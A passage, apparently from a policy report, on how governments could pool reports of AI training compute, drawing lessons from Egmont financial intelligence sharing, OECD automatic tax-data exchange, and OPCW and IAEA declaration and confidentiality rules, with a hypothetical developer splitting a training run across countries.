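For that later stage, Egmont is a good model. The authority that received a report keeps it and decides what to send, so a company's home government does not have to give a foreign institution the full record at the start. A leak by one member exposes only the cases that member had asked about or received. The consent rule also lets a sender limit who else sees the information, which is more important for a developer's plans than for a furniture shop's bank transfers.

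The Egmont Group's requirement that units be independent from the rest of the government is also worth copying. In November 2025 the group added 18 requirements for independence to its charter and gave existing members until 30 November 2028 to meet them. A unit must be able to decide which cases to analyze, which requests to answer and what to send. If it sits inside a larger agency, it needs its own premises and servers, and the parent agency must not have access to its data. The head of the unit should get the job on merit, and the government should need documented reasons to dismiss them.

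A compute authority would face at least as much political pressure as a financial intelligence unit. Many ministers would like to protect a national AI company, or at least avoid telling a rival government how much compute the company uses, whereas few want to protect a money launderer. Formal independence would make it harder for a minister to block an awkward reply, but it would help least where the developer works for the government.

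Egmont also shows that countries can begin sharing without a treaty or a large institution. Its members had a secure network two years after their first meeting, but they did not adopt a charter or set up a secretariat until 2007. A few countries with large data centers could start the same way, by agreeing on a report format and a secure channel.

The trust between FIUs is harder to copy. They have built it over 30 years of meetings, training and successful cases, against criminals whom nearly all governments say they want to catch. The Egmont Group considered how to cope with geopolitical conflict among its members and decided to keep its flexible rules and its apolitical, technical role. Delegates in Vilnius nevertheless reported that geopolitics was straining the trust that sharing depends on. Compute authorities would face that strain from their first exchange, because the customers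 in their reports may be the companies their governments rely on to win the competition in AI.

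## What does the automatic exchange of bank-account data show about routine sharing?

Tax authorities once had the same difficulty as Norway's compute authority in the Korsvik example. They could ask a foreign country for a taxpayer's bank records only if they already suspected the taxpayer. In September 2013 the G20 endorsed *automatic exchange*, in which countries regularly send each other a fixed set of data without waiting for a request. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, wrote the rules, called the Common Reporting Standard, in 2014, and the first countries exchanged data in 2017.

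By December 2025, 116 countries and territories were taking part in the automatic exchange of bank-account data, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). The information exchanged for 2024 covered 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. The head of Greece's tax authority was still quoting those totals in October 2026, Dnews' *Πιτσιλής* (2026) reports. For 2019, the OECD reported 84 million accounts and €10 trillion, according to the Tax Justice Network's *It's got to be automatic* (2020).

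### From the bank to the tax office abroad

Suppose a dentist who lives in Denmark has savings in a Singapore bank. The bank establishes that she is a Danish tax resident. After the year ends, it reports her balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to Singapore's tax authority in a fixed format. The authority sends the report to Denmark along with those on other Danish residents, and Danish officials compare it with her tax return. The report is sent whether or not anyone in Singapore suspects her, so Danish officials can learn of an account they didn't know existed.

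If the customer is a company, the bank must also find out how it earns its money. If most of its income comes from ordinary business, the company is "active", and the bank reports it only to the country where it is resident. If its income is mainly interest, dividends or rent, the company is "passive", and the bank must also identify the people who control it and send the report to the countries where they live as well. Customers declare which type they are, and the bank is supposed to check.

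### What the OECD carries and what it keeps

The files travel through the Common Transmission System, which a contractor built for the OECD. According to the OECD's *Common Transmission System Request for Information* (2023), the sending authority signs each file, compresses it and encrypts it so that only the receiving authority can open it. The system can read a label with the routing details but not the file's contents. It holds the encrypted file until the recipient collects it and keeps no copy afterwards. The OECD planned to replace the supplier by November 2026, but made keeping no copies a condition for any successor.

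The OECD therefore has worldwide totals but no database in which it could look up the dentist. A compute network could copy this design almost unchanged, although the labels might reveal more than they do in tax. The operator learns nothing from one file sent from Singapore to Denmark among some 150,000 transmissions a year. But if ten countries exchanged only the 130 reports assumed earlier, a file from Norway to Luxembourg could reveal that a group based in Luxembourg had started a large job. Authorities could prevent this by sending every partner a file on fixed days, even if it was empty.

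### Who may receive the data

National law requires banks to collect and report the data. Nearly all countries then exchange it under a multilateral treaty, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters. Their tax authorities settle the details in the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement.

According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), participating countries commit to exchanging data with all "interested appropriate partners", meaning those that want the data and meet the standards for keeping it confidential. They do not have to send data to every other signatory. The Global Forum, which monitors tax transparency, assesses a country's security before it receives any data and again afterwards. A country must correct any serious weaknesses before it receives data.

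A country that does not yet meet the requirements for receiving data can still send it. In 2025 Switzerland had 110 partners but exchanged data in both directions with only 84, according to Blick's *Schweiz jagt Steuersünder in Deutschland und Zypern* (2026). The other 26 sent data to Switzerland and got none back, because they did not meet the requirements or did not want any. A compute network could likewise take reports from a country with large data centers before trusting it with other countries' reports. The country would need some other reason to join, such as access to chips.

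Crypto-assets show that adding a new kind of business can take years, even with the treaty, security reviews and transmission system already in place. The OECD finished a reporting framework for them in June 2023, and the first exchanges are due in 2027. By November 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to the framework, but only 53 had signed the agreement to exchange (The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026)). That same month, the Swiss parliament announced that it had postponed its review of the partner list (KPMG's *Switzerland* (2025)). The Swiss government approved 57 partners a year later, for exchanges starting in 2028.

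The original standard also took about four years to get from the G20's endorsement to the first exchange. A compute standard would start without a treaty and, in most countries, without any duty on providers to report. A few governments dealing with a few large providers could move faster than a hundred tax authorities. They should still leave the filing threshold out of any treaty text, because the threshold could be outdated before the first exchange.

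### Less hidden money, and some that moved

Early studies used statistics on cross-border bank deposits to estimate the standard's effect. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that deposits in tax havens fell by 11.5%. The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals* explains that they compared havens with other countries between 2014 and 2017, and assumed that the standard should not reduce deposits outside the havens. Other studies of this kind estimated falls of up to 35%.

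Such statistics cannot show who owned the money or whether the owner had been hiding it. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, had much better data. They linked the roughly 650,000 reports that Denmark receives each year to individual tax returns, wealth records and cross-border transfers, and they ran an experiment with random audits. They then estimated what had happened to the money that would have stayed hidden without automatic exchange:

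| What happened | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | about 40% |
| Owners left it abroad but declared it | about 20% |
| Owners did not declare it, but auditors could now find it | about 10% |
| It stayed hidden | about 30% |

Most of the improvement came from people changing their behavior, and much less came from audits. If provider reports had a similar effect, developers would stop splitting their runs because they expected someone to add up the parts. The agency might then find very few split runs, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether it had deterred them or failed to detect them.

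The Danish tax authority also tried sending letters to people it knew had assets abroad, and more of them declared their income. A compute authority could similarly write to large customers at little cost.

The effect may be smaller outside Denmark, which has a well-funded tax authority, but later studies of France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements. The effect also depends heavily on the country where the bank is. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that researchers found no response to the standard in havens that enforced the rules weakly.

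Foreign banks also failed to report many accounts. When Danish taxpayers transferred money to or from their own accounts abroad, the foreign banks should have reported those accounts, but Denmark received no report in close to 30% of cases. Boas and colleagues point out that a tax haven's authorities have little incentive to check their banks, since another country collects the tax, and Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore. A Norwegian compute authority might care more, because a dangerous model trained partly in Norway could harm Norwegians too. But it would still be spending its own budget to complete a total that another authority calculates.

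A loophole may explain some of the missing reports. Parrinello describes leaked data showing that a bank on the Isle of Man did not itself have to report 81% of the money belonging to residents of participating countries. That duty fell instead to funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the customer controlled. The same could happen with resellers of computing power. If only resellers had to name the end user, and Korsvik secretly controlled Maple Ridge, the Canadian reseller in the example, Korsvik would be reporting on itself. The company that runs the chips should therefore also file a report.

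Both reports would then cover the same chips, and analysts could count them twice. Banks cause the same double counting when they report the full balance of a joint account once for each owner. When Denmark corrected for this, the total for individuals' holdings in financial centers fell by 41%. If the Canadian provider and Maple Ridge each reported 4 × 10^25 FLOP without saying that it was the same work, Korsvik's total would be 1.6 × 10^26 instead of 1.2 × 10^26.

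### The country that stayed out

The United States does not take part in the standard. Casi and colleagues found that deposits in tax havens fell by about $45 billion in the short term, while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. These figures do not prove that the same money moved, but they are consistent with some depositors moving their money to the one large financial center outside the system. In an August 2026 opinion piece, *Switzerland has done little more than bare minimum to improve transparency*, Knobel and Michel argue that looser American rules are still making the United States more attractive to foreigners.

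The United States has its own system, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. Foreign banks must report their American customers or pay a tax on certain income from the United States, and almost all have agreed to report. In its agreements with other governments, the United States acknowledges that it does not yet share as much information as it receives and promises to work toward equal exchange.

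The United States could treat compute as it has treated bank-account data. It already attaches conditions to chip exports, and could use them to obtain reports from foreign data centers while sending few in return. Its absence would harm the pool more than it harmed the tax standard, because American companies control about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute.

### The Bulgarian breach

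In July 2019 a hacker broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and a large amount of its data reached the media. The breach affected about 3% of the agency's databases and the records of 4 million living and 1.1 million dead citizens, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax data exchanges with Bulgaria remain halted after breach*. Some of the data came from the automatic exchange with other countries, and Tax Notes reported that this was the first breach of data exchanged under the standard.

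After a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, the Global Forum suspended other countries' obligation to send data to Bulgaria and sent a team of security experts, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). Switzerland stopped sending data until the Forum had approved Bulgaria's security fixes (International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*). Bulgaria kept sending data, to 65 partners in 2019 and 71 in 2020. It was evidently receiving data again by 2022, when an OECD review found that its partners had no concerns about how it received the data.

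The system requires a security assessment before a country receives data, but this did not prevent the breach in Bulgaria, which had already been receiving data. The OECD conceded that no process could rule out a breach. Still, the hacker did not get into the transmission system, and Bulgaria held only the exchanged data that it had collected or received itself, so it would not have held data on the Danish dentist's account in Singapore.

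Other interruptions have been harder to judge from outside. *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission* (Noseda, 2025), a letter to the OECD from a lawyer critical of the standard, cites a country that stopped transfers to a partner during an investigation of "a possible security incident", but names neither country. Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards, and the OECD's account of the suspension contains no details of any incident there.

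### Reports without a taxpayer

A tax authority can do little with a report if it cannot tell whom the report concerns. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, collected statistics from 16 countries, a few of which disclosed how many reports they could match to a resident. Germany could match 82%, Belgium 95%, and Norway and Spain 96% each. The rate was lower for accounts held by companies, at 72% in Belgium and 39% in Germany.

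One reason is that foreign banks often lack the identification number a company uses in its home country. Banks also struggle to identify owners. Denmark and Britain received the name of the real owner for only about 60% of accounts held through passive companies. Companies hold 3% of the reported accounts in the sample but 48% of the money.

Nearly all large customers of compute providers are companies, so the lower rates are the relevant ones. If an authority matched each report with a probability of 39%, independently of the others, it would match all three of Korsvik's reports only 6% of the time. At Belgium's 72%, it would match all three 37% of the time. Requiring a Legal Entity Identifier should improve matching a good deal.

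Matched data can also arrive too late. Before 2022, Norway made little use of the data it received, partly because it came late. Under the standard, countries exchanged the data for 2024 during 2025. On the same schedule, a 90-day training run that began in January 2027 would not appear in another country's files until 2028. The transmission system can handle small, frequent exchanges as well as large annual ones, so governments could send provider reports within days if they agreed to.

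### Where would Korsvik's reports go?

The dentist's report has an obvious destination because one country taxes her. It is less obvious where to send a report on a training run, which has no country of residence. The developer, its parent company, the chips and the people the finished model might harm can all be in different countries.

If governments applied the tax rules unchanged, reports on Korsvik would stay in the countries where providers filed them. Banks report customers who live abroad, but Korsvik uses a Norwegian subsidiary in Norway, a Japanese subsidiary in Japan and a Canadian reseller in Canada, so each provider has a local customer. Providers would not have to identify the subsidiaries' owners either, because the rules exempt active businesses, which include companies that develop AI models.

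A compute standard would have to remove both exemptions. Providers would identify the ultimate parent of every customer above the filing threshold, including customers behind a reseller, and the national authority would send the report to the parent's country. Luxembourg, where Korsvik's holding company is, would receive three reports of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. It could add them and find that the total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the run threshold of 10^26. Exchange between pairs of countries can therefore expose a split run if one country is in every pair.

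The arrangement would depend heavily on the parent company's country, which the developer could choose. Some wealthy people have bought citizenship in another country so that banks would report their accounts to the wrong government. Parrinello cites a study in which deposits in tax havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after those countries began selling it. A developer could similarly move its holding company to a country with a weak authority, or to one outside the network. If the parent were in a non-member country, nobody would receive the combined reports, and Norway, Japan and Canada would each keep one part of the information.

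Even an honest and capable Luxembourg authority might not receive every report. If Norway doubted Luxembourg's security and withheld its report, the reported total would fall below the run threshold. The three countries that could switch off the chips would not know about the whole run unless Luxembourg told them.

Tax authorities already have a way to send information back in that direction. A large multinational reports its income and taxes for each country to the tax authority in its parent company's country, which forwards the report to the countries where the group operates. Authorities send these *country-by-country reports* through the same transmission system. Luxembourg could forward Korsvik's own list of its compute purchases to the other three countries in the same way, so that each would see the total. If the parent company's country were not a member, the host countries could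 require the local subsidiaries to file the list instead.

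## How do the chemical-weapons and nuclear agencies use declarations and protect their secrets?

Once Luxembourg had sent Korsvik's list of purchases to Norway, Japan and Canada, four governments would know how much computing power the company was using and when. Companies and governments will resist this sharing unless they trust every recipient to keep the information secret.

Two international agencies already collect sensitive industrial information from states that distrust one another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 members respect the ban on chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Both rely on *declarations*, statements that a treaty requires a state to make to the agency, and both can send inspectors to verify them.

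### What a provider's report gives away

If somebody leaked the three reports on Korsvik, a rival could add up the compute, compare the total with what Korsvik's last model took, and guess how big an improvement to expect. It could also use the end dates to estimate when the new model will appear, and bring its own launch forward. At two dollars a chip-hour, the run costs about $200 million, which would interest Korsvik's investors and any provider about to negotiate its next contract. A thief or saboteur could learn from the addresses which data centers hold the partly trained model.

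These reports could also reveal government secrets. A full set of Japan's reports would show a foreign intelligence service how much large-scale computing Japanese companies rent and which providers they depend on. If civilian rentals fell suddenly and no data center had closed, the service might suspect that the Japanese government had taken over the chips.

The commercial secrets lose value quickly, since the dates of a training run matter much less once the model is on sale. Information about a country's capacity stays sensitive for longer because capacity changes more slowly. The reports contain no code, training data or finished model, so a leak would not let anyone copy Korsvik's work.

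A thief who wanted the model itself would go to the developer. RAND, an American research organization, ranks protection against such theft on five levels. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third level, which would "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". An international agency would attract thieves because it would hold reports on every large developer in one place.

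### From a chemical plant to The Hague

Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, or lists. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry needs, and factories often make those on Schedule 3 in large quantities. Every member must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities each year. The OPCW reminded members of this in April in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

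Suppose a British ink manufacturer used thiodiglycol in 2024, a Schedule 2 chemical that a weapons maker could turn into mustard gas. British law requires the company to report its use to the UK National Authority, which collects information from about 350 organizations through a secure online database. The National Authority then sends Britain's declaration to the OPCW over an encrypted exchange system. It filed the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, about two weeks before the deadline, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

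The OPCW receives national totals for small users rather than a report on each one. If a company handles less than a certain quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, the British office adds the company's figures to a national total. In 2025, 253 organizations reported this way, while only nine reported Schedule 2 activities large enough to declare individually. Each government could likewise give an international body a single figure for its smaller compute customers.

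Many members file late. The OPCW received 76 of 102 declarations on past activities by the 2024 deadline, although members have 90 days after the end of the year to prepare them (OPCW, 2025). By the end of May 2025, only 43 members had used the secure electronic exchange system to declare their 2024 activities, according to an OPCW (2025) progress report. A compute agency that wanted reports within 15 days would need its members to file much more promptly, but it would deal with far fewer countries and companies.

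### Who may read a declaration?

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, a state decides whether the information it hands over is confidential. The Director-General, who heads the agency's staff, can also classify information if its disclosure would do damage. The OPCW (2017) sets out three levels in its confidentiality policy:

| Level | Harm that disclosure could do | Examples |
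|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the convention, a state or a company | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production methods |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or trade secrets | Samples, plans of a site, lists of customers with the quantities each bought |

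A state may put its annual declaration at any of these levels. A provider's report on Korsvik would probably belong at the highest, because it is much like a line from a customer list with the quantity sold. The OPCW seldom needs to store such lists, since inspectors usually see them during a visit and the papers can stay at the plant. A compute pool would have to collect this kind of information routinely.

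A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, not who may receive it. The annex requires the agency to give every member the others' annual declarations, whatever their classification, so that each can be confident the others are keeping the ban. If a compute agency copied this rule, Norway's report on Korsvik would go to every member, including governments that support Korsvik's competitors.

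Access is much narrower among the agency's own staff. Each job description specifies what confidential information the employee may see. The agency must tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to read confidential information about that state, and it records each time somebody opens a file. An employee needs written permission in each case to see Highly Protected information. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that.

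These rules restrict what former employees may say, but the annex does not restrict where they may work. Analysts could take what they know to a competitor, so a compute agency should probably make them wait before joining a developer or provider.

As far as its work allows, the OPCW also stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. A compute agency could similarly give analysts a code for each corporate group and keep the list matching codes to names separately. Only the few people who contact national authorities about a match would need the list.

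Outsiders can sometimes identify a party even when an agency withholds its name, though. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW. The agency's report for 2024 names seven and calls the other "a State Party", because that country asked for its name to be highly protected. News organizations have long identified it as South Korea. There are so few large AI developers that outsiders could often guess the name behind a code, too.

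### The nuclear agency's smaller circle of readers

The IAEA's standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (INFCIRC/153) limits sharing much more strictly. Paragraph 5 forbids the agency to pass what it learns in one state to any other state, organization or person. The agency may give specific information to staff who need it for their inspection work and to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, but only as far as the agency's duties require. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors if the board and the countries concerned agree.

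This rule would be a better starting point for a compute agency than the OPCW's. The agency's analysts could compare reports from all members, and Norway, Japan and Canada would hear about Korsvik only because each had part of the run. Other governments would have to trust the agency when it said it had found nothing important elsewhere. The OPCW's members don't have to trust their agency as much, because they can read the declarations themselves.

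Sharing a confidential report with even 35 governments risks a leak. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran go to member states before each board meeting, and news agencies often quote them the same day. A report on a split training run would attract similar interest. The AI agency could tell a wider group that it was investigating a case without naming the developer or giving the run's total compute.

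INFCIRC/153 also lets a state keep especially sensitive information at home. If a government does not want to send a nuclear plant's design to Vienna, inspectors can study it in that country, provided it remains available for them to examine again. Norway could similarly report Korsvik's total to a compute agency but keep the detailed bills and traffic records in Oslo, where analysts could consult them.

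The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which many states have since accepted, gives inspectors access to more places. In return, a state can ask for *managed access*, meaning limits on what inspectors see, to protect trade secrets, physical security or information that would help someone build a bomb. These limits must not prevent inspectors from making sure that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

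The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways to protect secrets during *challenge inspections*, which one member can request if it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. Members requested no challenge inspections in 2024, according to the OPCW, so these methods have had little testing in real challenge inspections.

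Most of these measures would suit a data center. Inspectors can count racks of chips and read serial numbers with every screen turned off. They would need more access to determine what the chips had been used for, and a host could overuse its right to conceal things. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear inspections, observers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A compute agreement could make obstruction itself a violation, so the agency would not have to prove what the host was hiding.

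### What happens to military secrets?

Trager thought that states might need national-security exceptions from compute reporting. The two agencies deal with military activity in very different ways.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. Members may still make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, but they must declare these too. In 2025 OPCW inspectors visited Britain's facility for this work at the Porton Down defense laboratory. Britain also reports every year on its program for protection against chemical weapons, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

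States could accept chemical-weapons inspections of military sites because they had agreed to give up those weapons altogether. Hardly any government is offering to give up military AI, so the nuclear rules are probably a more realistic model.

Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a country without nuclear weapons can remove nuclear material from IAEA inspection for some military purposes, such as fueling a submarine. The country must tell the agency and promise not to use the material in a weapon, and the two sides must agree on how long the exemption lasts or what ends it. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but it has no right to classified knowledge of the military activity. Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA on what would be the first such arrangements.

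A compute agreement could contain a similar clause. Suppose Canada reserves 20,000 H100s for its armed forces. It would tell the agency how many chips it was exempting and from what date, but not what they were for. The agency would then know how much computing its records might be missing.

The number of military chips may itself be secret, however, and some governments would refuse to disclose it. Powerful states can also obtain large exceptions, as they did under the nuclear rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept inspections. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. If the United States and China demanded the same treatment for AI, the agency would mostly monitor countries that have few of the chips.

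### Do exports match imports?

The OPCW compares one country's declared exports with another's declared imports. This is the closest existing test of linking national reports in an international body, and the results are poor.

Each member declares the total amount of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it traded with each partner country during the year. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy occurs when one country declares a trade above a certain threshold and its partner declares nothing, or when both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes, so if Germany declared 120 tonnes of exports of one such chemical to Brazil and Brazil declared 85 tonnes of imports from Germany, the 35-tonne difference would be a discrepancy.

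| Declared trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between members | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with a discrepancy | 581 | 567 |
| Share with a discrepancy | 71% | 70% |
| Members involved | 92 | 89 |

The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center, which found similar rates in earlier years, and the 2023 figures come from the OPCW. The percentages are calculated from these figures. More than 25 years after the convention took effect, the two sides disagree about most large transfers, and this hardly improved between 2019 and 2023.

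Neither source explains the discrepancies, but the reporting method suggests several likely causes. Britain makes its companies report even tiny quantities of these chemicals, so its totals include shipments that a trading partner with a reporting minimum would leave out. If a cargo leaves Germany in late December and reaches Brazil in January, the two countries record it in different years. If a Dutch trader handles the sale, Brazil may record the Netherlands as the source. Some importers probably don't know they have to report.

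Annual totals make these errors hard to find. In the German example, the OPCW knows that 35 tonnes are in dispute, but the totals do not show which company or shipment is responsible, so officials in both countries have to go back to their companies and compare invoices. At a workshop in Madrid in October 2024, 28 people from 16 member countries exchanged advice on how to do this (OPCW, 2025).

Sending and receiving countries' declarations match much more often for the most dangerous chemicals. Members declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023. Both countries notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving country did so for the other. These transfers are rare, everyone involved knows they are sensitive, and both governments must notify the OPCW of each one at least 30 days ahead. On the figures assumed earlier, a compute pool would receive about 130 reports a year,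 so it would be more like this small group than the trade in industrial chemicals. That is a reason for optimism, although 29 transfers are not much evidence.

The IAEA can also compare reports on individual shipments. Under INFCIRC/153, a state reports changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. For each batch it gives the date, the quantity and, where there is one, the sender or recipient. The agency can then look for the other country's report on the same batch. Some differences are innocent, because the sender and the recipient weigh and analyze the material separately and no measurement is exact. The agency has to keep the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often they disagree.

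For specialized nuclear equipment, the Additional Protocol requires less paperwork. The exporting country reports its sales every quarter, and the importing country confirms them only if the agency asks. Under a similar rule for compute, Norway would report Korsvik's rental, and Luxembourg would confirm it on request after checking with the parent company. This would expose a false report but not a missing one, because the agency would have no reason to ask Luxembourg about Japan if the Japanese provider never filed.

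Both sides should therefore report large training runs routinely, as both sides of a derivatives trade do. National totals like those the OPCW compares would hide Korsvik's share among everyone else's, and annual declarations would arrive too late, as the yearly exchange of tax data does.

### Leaks and attacks

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate when a member alleges a leak, or even without a complaint if there are sufficient signs that somebody has broken the rules. During the investigation he can suspend an employee or withdraw access to files. If he finds a breach, he can discipline current staff. He can reprimand former staff, bar them from working for the agency again and cut some of their benefits. In a serious case he can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them.

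The penalties for former staff are mild compared with what a developer might pay for a competitor's plans. Prosecution would be a stronger deterrent, but it requires a country that has a suitable law and is willing to use it. States that joined a compute pool could agree in advance to make leaking its reports a crime.

A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a member and the agency about breaches of confidentiality. The members' annual conference appoints its 20 experts, four from each of five world regions, for two-year terms. They try mediation first. If that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can also bring a dispute with each other to the commission, and can agree beforehand to accept its decision.

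Under the OPCW annex, only states and the OPCW itself can take a dispute to the commission, so companies cannot complain directly. The OPCW is also not liable for leaks by its staff. If a compute agency had the same rules and leaked Korsvik's plans, Korsvik would have to persuade a government to complain for it. Norway, which filed the report, might not want to use its political influence for a company from Luxembourg. Companies would have more reason to accept a pool if they could complain directly and if the pool's members paid into a compensation fund.

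No known incident at either agency involved a mass theft of declarations. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The agency said the data came from an old server it had already shut down, and that no confidential inspection data had leaked. An agency that pools compute reports should therefore delete old ones on a fixed schedule, particularly since most would have little use after the 18-month counting period suggested earlier.

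In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers next door to the OPCW's headquarters. The trunk of their car, parked at a hotel, held equipment for breaking into the agency's wireless network. At the time, the OPCW was working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the officers, and made the case public in October. Russia denied that they had been spying. The OPCW later opened a special fund, to which members can contribute, for cybersecurity and protecting its buildings.

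Russia, as a member, was already entitled to see other countries' annual declarations, so the officers were presumably after something else, such as material from the investigations. Members of a compute agency might also spy on it, because a government that could legally see only the matches concerning its own territory would have a motive to steal the rest.

Another leak came from inside the OPCW in 2019, when an unpublished engineering assessment from its Douma investigation appeared online. The OPCW concluded the following year that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters saw them as whistleblowers who objected to how the agency had reached its findings. A compute agency's analysts may also disagree, for instance about whether three reports describe the same training run. They would be less tempted to go to the press if they could put a dissenting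 opinion before the member states.

### What inspectors could check in a data center

Both agencies track materials that inspectors can weigh. If a plant had ten tonnes of a chemical in January, received five and used eight, it should have seven left. An inspector who finds only four knows that something is wrong, even if the plant's documents all look correct.

Chips allow a similar check against purchase records. This is easier in one respect than in the nuclear industry, because there are fewer manufacturers to track. Each type of sensitive equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

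Computing leaves no material for inspectors to weigh. A month after the Korsvik run finishes in Norway, an inspector could still find the 15,300 chips, but only the provider's records would show whether they had trained a model or stood idle. So providers would have to keep their bills and power measurements in a form that nobody could alter later, or inspectors would have to visit during the run.

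Such visits need not take a prohibitive amount of inspectors' time. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, which took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. If visits to data centers took the same amount of work, an agency could check all 130 reports with about 1,450 inspector-days. The OPCW can visit only a small share of its 5,072 inspectable sites each year, so it concentrates on the most dangerous. In 2024 it inspected 39% of Schedule 1 facilities and 3% of Schedule 3 sites.

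Inspections also improve the declarations. In 108 of the 200 visits, the OPCW recommended adding information to them. Three more visits were unnecessary, because errors in the declarations had made the plants appear to qualify for inspection. Reports on compute would probably contain just as many mistakes at first, and an agency with no right to visit would find fewer of them.

Visits and questions achieve much less against a government determined to hide something. Syria declared its chemical weapons program in 2013, and OPCW experts spent the next decade asking about gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and work on six chemical agents. When the government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the agency had raised were still unresolved.

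## Which laws restrict sending customer data to an international body?

Treaties oblige states to give the OPCW and the IAEA confidential information. No treaty obliges them to share information about compute, so a cloud company or an official who sent a customer's records to an international agency today would have to obey ordinary laws on privacy, trade secrets and data exports.

Those laws cover different parts of a provider's report. Privacy law protects *personal data*, which is information about an identifiable person, such as the employee who manages Korsvik's cloud account. Trade-secret law protects information a company keeps confidential, which for Korsvik would include how much compute it buys. A government may also restrict the export of information that could harm the country if it leaked, whoever it is about.

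Suppose Korsvik does a third of its training run in Frankfurt and a third in Guiyang, a data-center hub in southwest China, and an international agency wants the reports on both parts.

### How much of a report concerns people?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people, not companies. Its preamble explicitly excludes a company's name, legal form and contact details. Korsvik's Legal Entity Identifier, its parent company, the number of chips it rented, the dates and the total FLOP are therefore not personal data. In 2010, the EU Court of Justice recognized a small exception for companies whose name identifies a person.

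Many of the contact, payment and login details covered by the 2024 American draft would be personal data, but analysts rarely need them to link reports. A national authority could keep the personal data in the country and send the international agency only the company's details.

The difficult case is a founder who personally owns several subsidiaries, because then only the founder's name connects the reports. Even so, the agency would receive data on only 650 people a year if each of the 130 annual reports assumed earlier named five people.

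The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* is relevant to whether the authority could replace the owner's name with a code. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in coded form. People complained that the Board had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed.

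According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. But the sender's duty to inform those people applies before any transfer, whether or not the recipient could identify them. The Court sent the dispute back to the lower court, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case arose under the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data identically, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes.

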